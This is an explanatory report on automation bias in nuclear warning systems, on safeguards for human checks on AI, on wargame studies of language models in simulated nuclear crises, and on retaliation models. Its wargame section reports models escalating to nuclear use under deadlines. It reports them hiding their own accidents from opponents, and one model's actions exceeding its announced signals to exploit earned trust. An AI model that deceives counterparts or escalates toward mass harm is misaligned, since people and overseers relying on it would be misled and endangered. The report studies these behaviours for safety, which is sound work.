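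*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes this Patriot accident and another that year, which together killed three people, as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated decision aid started the cascade, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier for the error to go through. Petrov had reasons from outside the computer to doubt it, but the Patriot's crew apparently had few, because the system that should have contradicted the first error had also failed. The crew also had good reason to hurry if the missile was real.

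### What an alarm is worth

Most alarms in quiet times are false because real attacks are so rare, but in a crisis an identical alarm can be far more likely to be real. As an illustration, take an invented detector that catches 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of cases where there is no attack. If *p* is the chance of an attack beforehand, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.999*p* / (0.999*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)).

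In quiet times *p*, the chance of attack before any alarm, might be 1 in 100,000, and an alarm then means roughly a 1% chance of attack. In a severe crisis *p* might be 1%. In 100,000 such cases, the detector catches 999 of the 1,000 attacks and raises 99 false alarms in the other 99,000 cases, so an alarm means a 91% chance of attack. An officer who sees "99.9%" on a screen needs to know whether it is the detector's accuracy or the chance that the country is under attack.

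Officials can only estimate *p*. If they put it at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will think an alarm is 91% likely to be real when the correct figure is 9%. Wright makes the same point about the Greenland radar, noting that people might have read the same ambiguous data differently in a period of high tension. If one AI system both processes the sensor data and writes the intelligence assessments that persuade officials there is a crisis, a single fault can distort both the alarm and their estimate of *p*.

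An independent sensor can correct much of the error. Suppose a radar would miss a real attack 1% of the time and almost never gives a false alarm. If it detects nothing after the crisis alarm, the chance of attack falls from 91% to about 9%. That risk is still frightening, but the drop is a strong reason to wait, provided the officer has time to wait until the radar could have detected an attack.

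### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure how readily people follow a machine, but they cannot reproduce the fear or stakes of a real crisis. In the largest experiment on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. They surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, five of which have nuclear weapons (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide and the picture hid some or all of the aircraft's identifying features.

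In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Calling an AI extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points on average.

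Experience with AI made a larger difference, and reliance was highest among people with a moderate amount of it. In the statistical model, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time after AI advice, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, while those who got every round right switched 18% of the time. Among people who did poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased.

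The main measure is flawed because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to listen to advice. Only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI fully correctly, so there is little data at the top of the knowledge scale. The study is good evidence that a little familiarity with AI is associated with greater reliance on it, but weaker evidence of how often a trained operator would accept a bad recommendation.

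A smaller experiment, for an undergraduate thesis, came closer to Petrov's situation. It gave 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. One group had no AI. A second group had what it believed was an AI adviser, which gave sound assessments in the first four crises. A third group had the same adviser, but in one of those four crises the adviser rated a plainly low-risk situation as highly dangerous. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

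In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% attacked, compared with 8.8% of those without AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail. Seeing one obvious failure therefore seems to have removed the AI's whole effect.

The result is striking, but the evidence for it is limited. The difference between the first two groups is about eight people, and most participants said they had no relevant expertise. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have followed a confident colleague just as readily. Real officers might be more careful because the stakes are higher, or less careful because they are tired, rushed and used to a system that has been right for years.

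The two studies suggest that general familiarity with AI is a poor substitute for seeing the particular system fail. If the pattern in the nine-country survey is causal, a short introductory course might even increase reliance on AI. Both experiments predate the much more capable models of 2026. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so its operators see fewer failures and have less reason to keep checking.

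### Human error and the case for faster machines

People also make bad decisions without AI. Nearly 9% of the participants who had no AI adviser ordered a strike based on indicators that looked fairly harmless. Long argues that American warning systems are already highly automated, so AI would probably add only modestly to the risk of a false alarm. He thinks AI could prevent some human errors, such as the targeting mistake that led American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

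Too little trust in AI is also dangerous. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that operators may dismiss a reliable system entirely and hesitate when speed is critical. An officer who rejected every warning would never start a war over a false alarm, but would be useless as a check.

Better detection has given leaders more time before. The National Security Archive says that the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, while the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30. AI might add a few more minutes, as Mineiro hoped, but only if the people in charge use them to think. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable argued that the slowness of human diplomacy helps to calm a crisis, which is a reason not to rush the discussion of how to respond, even when detection is fast.

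### Requirements for an effective check

A human check on AI works only if the person can disagree with the machine and act on that judgment. To do that, the person needs evidence the machine has not already filtered. In June 1980 a faulty chip made an American warning computer report 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines, and commanders called off the response because the satellites and radars showed no missiles. Officers who work with AI need the same separate access to satellite and radar data. Even when that data appears to confirm a warning, the warning may be wrong, because a false alarm could coincide with a genuine missile test, as the political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out.

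Officers also need to know which statements come from a machine. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) treats this as a minimum, along with the ability to challenge the AI's assumptions and confidence levels. The label identifying AI text has to stay attached when somebody copies the text into a briefing. It should also list the AI's sources, so that officers do not mistake two reports based on one satellite image for independent confirmation. A confidence figure should come with an explanation of what it measures. For a warning system, that means giving the detector's error rates separately from the assumed chance of attack, and showing how the confidence figure changes if that assumption is wrong.

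The rules have to give officers the power to reject a machine's assessment. If Orlando is right about Soviet procedure, Petrov stopped the alarm by departing from it, and a safe system should not depend on an officer being willing to do that. Regulations should let the person on duty mark an assessment as doubtful and demand another source, without proving the machine wrong. They should also protect officers who reject a warning in good faith, because otherwise agreeing with the computer will be safer for their careers.

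To reject an assessment, a person needs at least enough time for the slowest independent source to report. If radar can confirm a satellite's report only after seven minutes, a person who must judge it within three cannot use the radar. The European Leadership Network recommends keeping missiles at lower readiness and testing hotlines regularly to give leaders more time to find out what is happening. States can also build delays into the response itself.

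Instructors should plant errors in training exercises. An operator may work for years without seeing a good system fail, and the crisis experiment suggests that a single memorable failure can restore caution. Instructors should mix false warnings with realistic true ones, because a crew that hears only false ones will learn to ignore the alarm. Participants in the Federation's roundtable wanted evaluators to test operators and AI together under realistic conditions. Testing the software alone would not show whether its users had stopped checking its output.

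Such exercises need equipment that has no connection to the live warning system. According to the National Security Archive, the 1979 alarm occurred when test software appeared on the live display, and NORAD could never reproduce the exact failure. The alarm is usually blamed instead on a training tape that somebody loaded by mistake. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. The Defense Department built a separate training facility only after the alarm.

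Governments can check all of this through fail-safe reviews, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative defines as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The European Leadership Network wants reviewers to examine whether anyone could corrupt the AI's data or outputs, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. It also wants states to repeat the reviews as the technology changes, since a model update could invalidate an earlier result.

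Saltini and Pan suggest that states limit the risk of an accidental nuclear launch to, for example, less than 1 in 10 million per year, and estimate it with event trees, which regulators use for nuclear power stations. An event tree starts with a failure and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system falsely reports a serious threat once every ten years, automatic cross-checks miss 1% of these errors, operators pass on 1% of the remaining errors, and leaders act on 1% of those that reach them. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or exactly 1 in 10 million per year. If operators come to trust the system and pass on 30% instead of 1%, the risk is 30 times the limit, even though humans are still in the loop at the same stages.

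Nobody could confirm a risk that small by observation, and Saltini and Pan concede that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly. The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is untrue if a leader trusts the same AI as the operators. In practice, the method is useful for showing reviewers which safeguard matters most and how much the total depends on guesses about human behaviour. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to calculate the risk with any confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable figure is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show governments that promising human control is not enough.

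## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI would make the decisions that the first proposal reserves for people. In most of these experiments, a language model plays or advises a country's leader in a crisis and picks from a list of actions that goes up to nuclear war. The models often choose nuclear options, but how often depends heavily on the test's rules and wording.

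### The first tests, in 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, run invented countries in simulated scenarios that included an invasion and a cyberattack. According to the team's policy brief, published by Stanford HAI (2024), all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, and that nuclear strikes were rare.

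The most escalatory and unpredictable of the five models was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behavior. Rivera's team concluded that such training is important for safety. Later tests complicated this conclusion, because a model with this training could be restrained in one setting and very aggressive in another.

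In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, which gave them no nuclear options. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed.

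### Payne's nuclear crisis game

A much longer test followed in February 2026, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

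Each turn has three stages. The model first assesses the situation, including how far it can trust the opponent's statements. It then predicts the opponent's next move. Finally, it announces what it intends to do (the signal) and chooses what it will actually do (the action), which can differ from the signal. Both sides move at the same time, so neither sees the other's signal or action until the turn is over.

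The actions form an escalation ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models see only a description of each action, but each action has a hidden number between −95 and 1,000. The side whose action has the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. Nuclear-level actions carry a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which moves the action up one to three steps. The opponent sees the more severe action and is not told that it was an accident.

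The table gives Payne's main results. The threshold columns cover each model's 14 appearances, where a game that a model played against itself counts as two. The last two columns exclude those games.

| Model | Reached tactical-use level | Reached strategic-threat level | Reached all-out nuclear war | Signals matched actions | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
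| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

### How often the models crossed nuclear thresholds

In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening strategic strikes, for example on major cities. The 95% figure is easy to misread because the university's announcement, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses it for signalling, which includes alerts and threats, in the headline and for tactical use in the text. The tactical count may also overstate how often anyone fired a weapon, because it includes every action numbered 450 or higher, and two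 of these (850 and 950) are threats of a strategic attack.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, in a scenario whose instructions said that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, adds that both games then ended immediately, so nobody could see how the model would have reacted to the accident.

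Accidents affected 46 turns across the tournament. The models received notice of their own accidents and a prompt to consider telling the opponent, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. This is worrying for any arrangement in which, before retaliating, a state must decide whether an attack was intended.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It reached the tactical level in every game with a deadline, but in only one of six without one. In one scenario, the side holding more territory at the end of turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. Its generated reasoning described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but the alternative as "certain strategic defeat".

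Payne's games with deadlines had their own scenarios, which may explain part of the change. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), published in May, gives a cleaner comparison from 320 games without nuclear weapons. When four models knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war, compared with 65% in the basic version. Letting the models communicate reduced the figure to 42.5%.

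### Whether the models did what they announced

Signals matched actions about 70% of the time on average, but Claude's reliability depended on the stakes. At the lower levels of the ladder, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the middle range, from just below a nuclear demonstration to the first nuclear strikes, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when stakes are low and exploiting it later.

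Part of the pattern may come from the scale. Payne counts a signal and an action as matching if they are within 50 points. Limited sanctions score 20 and artillery exchanges 60, so a model that announced the first and carried out the second would still count as honest. Higher on the ladder, most neighbouring steps are 75 to 150 points apart, so a difference of even one such step counts as a mismatch.

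GPT-5.2 usually did what it announced. Without a deadline, it mostly announced restraint, and its opponents came to treat pressuring it as safe. Under a deadline, that reputation misled them. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's false alarms might be hiding a real strike but predicted only a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike. In another, Gemini expected all-out conventional war, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". These were the only two games in which the accident rule turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out nuclear war.

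### Threats, credibility and concessions

Nuclear threats seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at the tactical level or above, the figure is 18% in Payne's main text but 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" led to de-escalation in 77 of 285 cases (27%).

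These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after non-nuclear moves. A 10% baseline would mean the threats helped, while 40% would mean they made matters worse. GPT-5.2 also issued 241 of the 285 explicit threats and often failed to carry them out, so the 27% figure mostly reflects how opponents responded to one model whose threats had lost credibility.

Payne also reports that credible threats sped up conflict. Deterrence theory usually predicts the opposite, because a state that believes a threat has a reason to hold back. This finding comes from the three games in which a model played itself. In Claude's game against itself, it rated both sides as highly credible, and the game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Payne's explanation is that each side believed the other would escalate and so escalated first.

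But the GPT-5.2 game also had high credibility on both sides, and it ran for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini gave low credibility ratings, yet its game reached the nuclear level on the first turn. The scenarios also differed. The finding therefore rests on a single fast game, and another game with the same credibility ratings is evidence against it. A more modest reading fits all of Payne's results better, namely that a reputation for keeping one's word restrains an opponent only if the promised response is one the opponent wants to avoid.

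In roughly 650 choices, no model used any of the ladder's eight concessions, which range from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action the models chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times. In ordinary language that is a withdrawal, but Payne places it at zero on the ladder and does not count it as a concession.

Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder for models than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game gave a player that followed its rules closely little reason to concede. A side that chooses a lower action than its opponent loses territory, and the score doesn't count deaths. The instructions in several scenarios also warned that a state that backed down would lose its allies or face new challenges.

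### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, published a broader test in August 2026. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 short scenarios. Half concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest concern arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other states from acquiring them. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advises and adding sentences that increase the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

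In the escalation scenarios, the model recommends no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers, and Claude never did. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but it also recommended no escalation most often, at 58%.

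A model's behavior in a crisis did not predict its behavior in other scenarios. Claude was among the models that escalated least forcefully, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. Every model almost always advised against acquiring nuclear weapons.

Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, since some states threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Telling the model that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate significantly for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM.

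The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five of a model's answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 40% of the time on a given question and two officers each ask it once, there is a 48% chance that only one of them gets a nuclear recommendation, and neither would know that the answer depended partly on chance.

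Multiple-choice prompts leave out much of what a real adviser might say. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of the prompts, models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original two options did not allow. A high refusal rate on arms control may therefore partly reflect the lack of a middle option.

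### The language of the prompt

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests whether the language of a prompt changes a model's recommendation. The study appeared in August 2026, but its runs date from 1 March. The model advises a state called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha has armed its nuclear weapons. Its rival has none and cannot retaliate, and launching guarantees victory. The prompt describes Alpha's leadership as expecting to win and contains nothing about civilians or ethics.

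Touchent used three versions of the crisis, in which Alpha was losing, tied or already winning. He ran each of nine models 30 times on each version in each of four languages: English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table shows how often four of the models launched, with the English figure before the Japanese one.

| Model | Alpha losing | Tied | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
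| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Running the simulation in Japanese reduced launches only in models that sometimes chose not to launch in English. GPT-5.2 and three others launched in nearly every case, regardless of language. Other languages sometimes made a model more aggressive. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro launched in 53% of English runs but in every French and Portuguese run.

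A second experiment suggests that the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the question. When Touchent prompted Claude Sonnet in English and told it to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs in which Alpha was already winning. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37%. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral duty or civilian deaths, and Touchent suspects that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons carry more of these associations. Nobody outside the AI companies can check this against the training data. Adding the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so a seemingly redundant instruction can matter as much as the choice of language.

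### From the game to a real crisis

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 nuclear studies. In Payne's game, it was restrained until a deadline approached. In Touchent's, it launched almost every time, even against a defenceless rival it had already beaten. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers. Each result reflects the study's rules and instructions as well as the model, so none shows the model's general tendency to use nuclear weapons. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (May 2026), which tested eight models on an imagined dispute over Greenland, found that all of them escalated more when the prompt presented the dispute in terms of coercion.

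A model's objectives may matter most in whether it escalates. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game run at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed states. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had instead blamed escalation on training data full of coercive strategy and deterrence theory. League and Dawson made only a few runs and do not name their models, and they accept that their results cannot settle the question. Both explanations could be true, since an instruction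 to win may bring out habits that a model learned from strategic texts.

Models may act differently in these games than in a real crisis because nobody dies. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. The refusals suggest that models may treat a question differently if they take it to be real. Human players also know that a wargame is fictional, and League and Dawson note that such games push people towards action. It would therefore be fairer to compare Payne's 95% with human players in the same game than with the record of real leaders since 1945. But Payne, Touchent and Jensen's team had no human players. Lamparth's team did, but its crisis had no nuclear options and its models are now old.

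No government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use. The nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao says in Jacobs's article *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that major powers already use AI in wargames, but that it is uncertain how far they use it to support actual military decisions. A model is more likely to advise people in a crisis than to make the decision itself. The simulations leave out the person who could question its advice, but that person would be a limited safeguard because people tend to defer to machines.

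An armed force considering such an adviser can learn more from how much its answers vary than from any launch rate. A model whose recommendation changes with the language, a deadline or a second attempt should not give a leader a single recommended option. Testers can look for these faults by asking the same question many times under different conditions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, thinks looking for such faults is the proper use of open-ended wargames with language models today. He argues that no such game should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument, open to outside audit, that the system is safe for that use.

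All these results also go out of date quickly. The newest models in the three nuclear studies date from early 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones. Better reasoning might make a model more consistent, but could also make it better at pursuing whatever goal the prompt sets. To try to separate the causes, League and Dawson propose running one fixed model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only whether it has a set goal and whether it picks its moves from a menu.

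## How the threat of measured retaliation deters

The second proposal asks states to announce in advance how they would retaliate in proportion to an attack. Such an announcement can change only what a rival expects to lose by attacking, not what it would gain. The expected loss depends on several parts of the threat.

The threshold determines which acts bring a response. The probability of a response depends on whether the state can detect the attack and identify the attacker, and whether it is willing to carry out the threat. The size of the response determines how much it hurts the attacker. Timing matters because a rival can easily connect a response within hours to the act that prompted it, while a response months later looks like a new attack. The rival also needs assurance that it will be safe if it holds back, since otherwise the threat gives it no reason to do so.

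### Commitment and chance

Retaliation cannot undo an attack and may provoke another, so a rival may doubt that the victim would retaliate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a state can make its threat more believable through commitment, which means deliberately giving up some of its freedom to back down. A public promise to retaliate commits the state mildly, because breaking it would damage its reputation. Stationing troops where any attack would kill some of them commits it more strongly. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling stressed that a threat also contains a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. An intruder whom a guard orders to halt will do so only if he believes that the guard would otherwise shoot and that halting will prevent it.

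Commitment works less well for a threat to start a war that would destroy both sides. For this case, Schelling described the "threat that leaves something to chance." A state takes a step, such as moving its forces into close contact with its rival's, that creates some risk of a war nobody would choose. The rival can end the risk by giving way, and no leader has to decide to start a war that would destroy their own country. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, recalls that Schelling called such a crisis a "competition in risk-taking," which the side more willing to risk catastrophe tends to win, whatever the balance of weapons.

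A published, proportionate response is meant to leave less to chance, but any exchange of fire between nuclear powers might still escalate out of control. The remaining danger helps deter the rival, though the state making the threat faces it too.

### When a proportionate threat deters

A simple model shows how the parts fit together. All its numbers are illustrative. An attack of size *x* brings the attacker a gain of *gx*. With probability *p* it also brings a response that costs the attacker *kx*, where *k* is the response ratio. The expected cost is *pkx*, so the threat deters when

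*pk* > *g*.

If *g* is 0.3, the response ratio has to be above 0.375 when a response is 80% likely, and above 0.6 when it is only 50% likely. The condition depends on what the rival expects, so a leader who reliably keeps to an announced policy can satisfy it without an automatic mechanism.

Whether a strictly proportionate response deters an attack does not depend on the attack's size, so it deters attacks of every size or none at all. If the ratio of retaliation to attack is slightly too low, the rival does best to launch the largest attack it can. A response that grows faster than the attack would deter large attacks better. But Berman, Khadka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deterrence Through Response Curves* that such a response also makes it easier for one unexpectedly damaging strike to start a runaway exchange.

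Deterrence also depends on assuring the rival that it won't be punished if it holds back. If *r* is the chance that it suffers the same punishment anyway, the threat works when (*p* − *r*)*k* > *g*. With *p* at 0.8, *k* at 0.5 and *g* at 0.3, the threat works when *r* is zero, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. If *r* rises to 0.3, the left side falls to 0.25 and the threat fails, even though the state is still as likely to punish an attack.

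Schelling's element of chance can make up for a response that is too small. If each retaliation also carries a probability *c* of a disaster that does damage *D* to each side, the threat deters when *p*(*kx* + *cD*) > *gx*. For an attack of size 10, with *g* at 0.3, *p* at 0.8 and *k* at 0.25, the attacker gains 3 and expects to lose 2 without the risk of disaster, so it attacks. Adding a 0.2% risk of a disaster that does 1,000 in damage raises the expected loss to 3.6, which is enough to deter the attack. But the defender runs the same risk each time it retaliates, and over 100 retaliations the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%.

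### How exchanges grow or fade

A high response ratio deters better, but it also makes an exchange harder to stop. Each side responds to the attack it perceives, which may seem more severe than the other side intended. According to McClafferty, leaders add to this misperception because they see their own military actions as defensive and assume that an adversary's actions are hostile, even when these are limited.

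Suppose both sides overestimate every attack by a factor *m* of 1.2 and always reply at a response ratio of 0.9. The victim of an attack of size 1 perceives it as 1.2 and sends back 1.08. The first side overestimates that reply and sends back about 1.17. Each reply is 8% larger than the one before, so the size of the replies doubles about every nine replies, although both governments believe they are returning less than they received.

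Each reply is *mk* times the size of the previous one. If the two sides have different values of *mk*, the exchange dies out only when the product of those values is below 1. If they have the same value and it is below 1, the total harm, including the first attack, is 1/(1 − *mk*) times the harm from the first attack. The table uses an *m* of 1.2 and, in the last column, a response probability of 0.8.

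| Response ratio *k* | Each reply compared with the last | Total harm compared with the first attack | Deters attacks with *g* below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.08 | No limit | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 25 times | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.5 times | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | About 1.6 times | 0.24 |

At a ratio of 0.8 the exchange fades, but the violence takes 17 replies to halve. A ratio of 0.5 ends the exchange quickly but does not deter the more tempting attacks. One restrained side can make up for a less restrained one. If one side's ratio is 1.2 and the other's is 0.5, the product of their *mk* values is 1.44 × 0.6, or about 0.86, so the exchange fades.

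For retaliation to deter an attack and the exchange to fade, the ratio has to lie between *g*/*p* and 1/*m*. With *g* at 0.3, *p* at 0.8 and *m* at 1.2, any ratio from about 0.38 to 0.83 meets both conditions. If the first attack has only a 30% chance of bringing a response, the ratio has to be above 1 to deter, and no ratio meets both conditions. Making a response more likely, or helping each side read the other more accurately, therefore does more good than raising the ratio. Governments will not know these values precisely, and *m* probably rises in a crisis, so they would be unwise to choose a ratio near the upper limit.

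### Tit-for-tat when players make mistakes

Tit-for-tat is the best-known rule for answering like with like. A player starts peacefully and then copies whatever the other player did last. Two players who follow it perfectly never fight. But if one wrongly believes that the other has attacked, it strikes back, and the two then take turns attacking until one of them makes another mistake. That may end the cycle or lead both to attack in the same round.

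If each player misreads the other's move in 1% of rounds, each ends up attacking half the time in the long run. The result is the same for any smaller error rate above zero, because copying the other's last move prolongs a feud as much as it prolongs peace. Players can break the cycle by ignoring some apparent attacks. If both ignore one in ten, each attacks in about 8% of rounds, and if both ignore one in three, each attacks in about 2%. But ignoring a third of attacks also lowers the probability of a response by a third, so each response has to be 1.5 times as large to deter as well as before.

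### When nobody is sure who attacked

A state may also retaliate against the wrong country. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) models this problem with cyberattacks in mind. One of several potential attackers may get a chance to strike, and the defender sees only an imperfect signal of what happened. The defender can miss an attack, detect one that never happened or blame the wrong party. Because it benefits from punishing the culprit but loses by punishing an innocent party, it retaliates only when it is sure enough.

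Suppose the defender needs to be 60% sure who attacked before it retaliates. It has two equally likely suspects, A and B, and its evidence points to the right one 70% of the time. If the evidence points to B, B is 70% likely to be guilty, and the defender retaliates. But if A starts attacking three times as often as B, the same evidence makes B only about 44% likely to be guilty and A about 56%. Neither reaches 60%, so the defender doesn't retaliate, and B can attack without punishment whenever the evidence points to B. In the model, a more aggressive A encourages everyone else to attack, because the defender becomes more likely to suspect A of their attacks. Baliga and colleagues cite the cyberattack on the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, which, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence disguised as the work of North Korea.

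Better information does not always improve deterrence. A sensor that detects more attacks without showing who launched them leaves the defender with more cases in which it is unsure who attacked. A method that sometimes identifies the attacker with certainty can make the defender more reluctant to retaliate when the evidence is only suggestive. In the model, deterrence always improves if the defender both detects more attacks and identifies who launched them, or if it has fewer false alarms.

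In the model, a defender that can commit to a retaliation policy in advance deters every attacker better, but its best policy may be to retaliate less after some kinds of evidence. This is because once the policy prevents most real attacks, false alarms and false accusations make up a larger share of the remaining weak signals. A defender that publishes its policy should therefore promise to respond, but only when it has good evidence. The model leaves out the fear of counter-retaliation. It is probably more relevant to cyberattacks, sabotage and terrorism than to missiles, whose launch points sensors can often locate.

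### Clear and ambiguous thresholds

A clear threshold prevents a rival from starting a war by mistake, but the rival also learns how much it can do without punishment. Suppose that a state retaliates at a ratio of 1 against every attack of size 10 or more and ignores anything smaller, and that *g* is 0.3. A rival who knows this can gain almost 3 from an attack of just under 10 without facing retaliation, and can do the same again the next month.

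Now suppose the rival knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. An attack of size *x* then brings a response with probability *x*/20, and the rival's expected gain is 0.3*x* − *x*²/20. This gain is highest, at 0.45, for an attack of size 3. Ambiguity has cut the size of the most attractive attack by more than two-thirds. But a rival who wrongly feels sure that the threshold is near 20 may launch an attack of 15 and provoke retaliation that a clear warning would have prevented.

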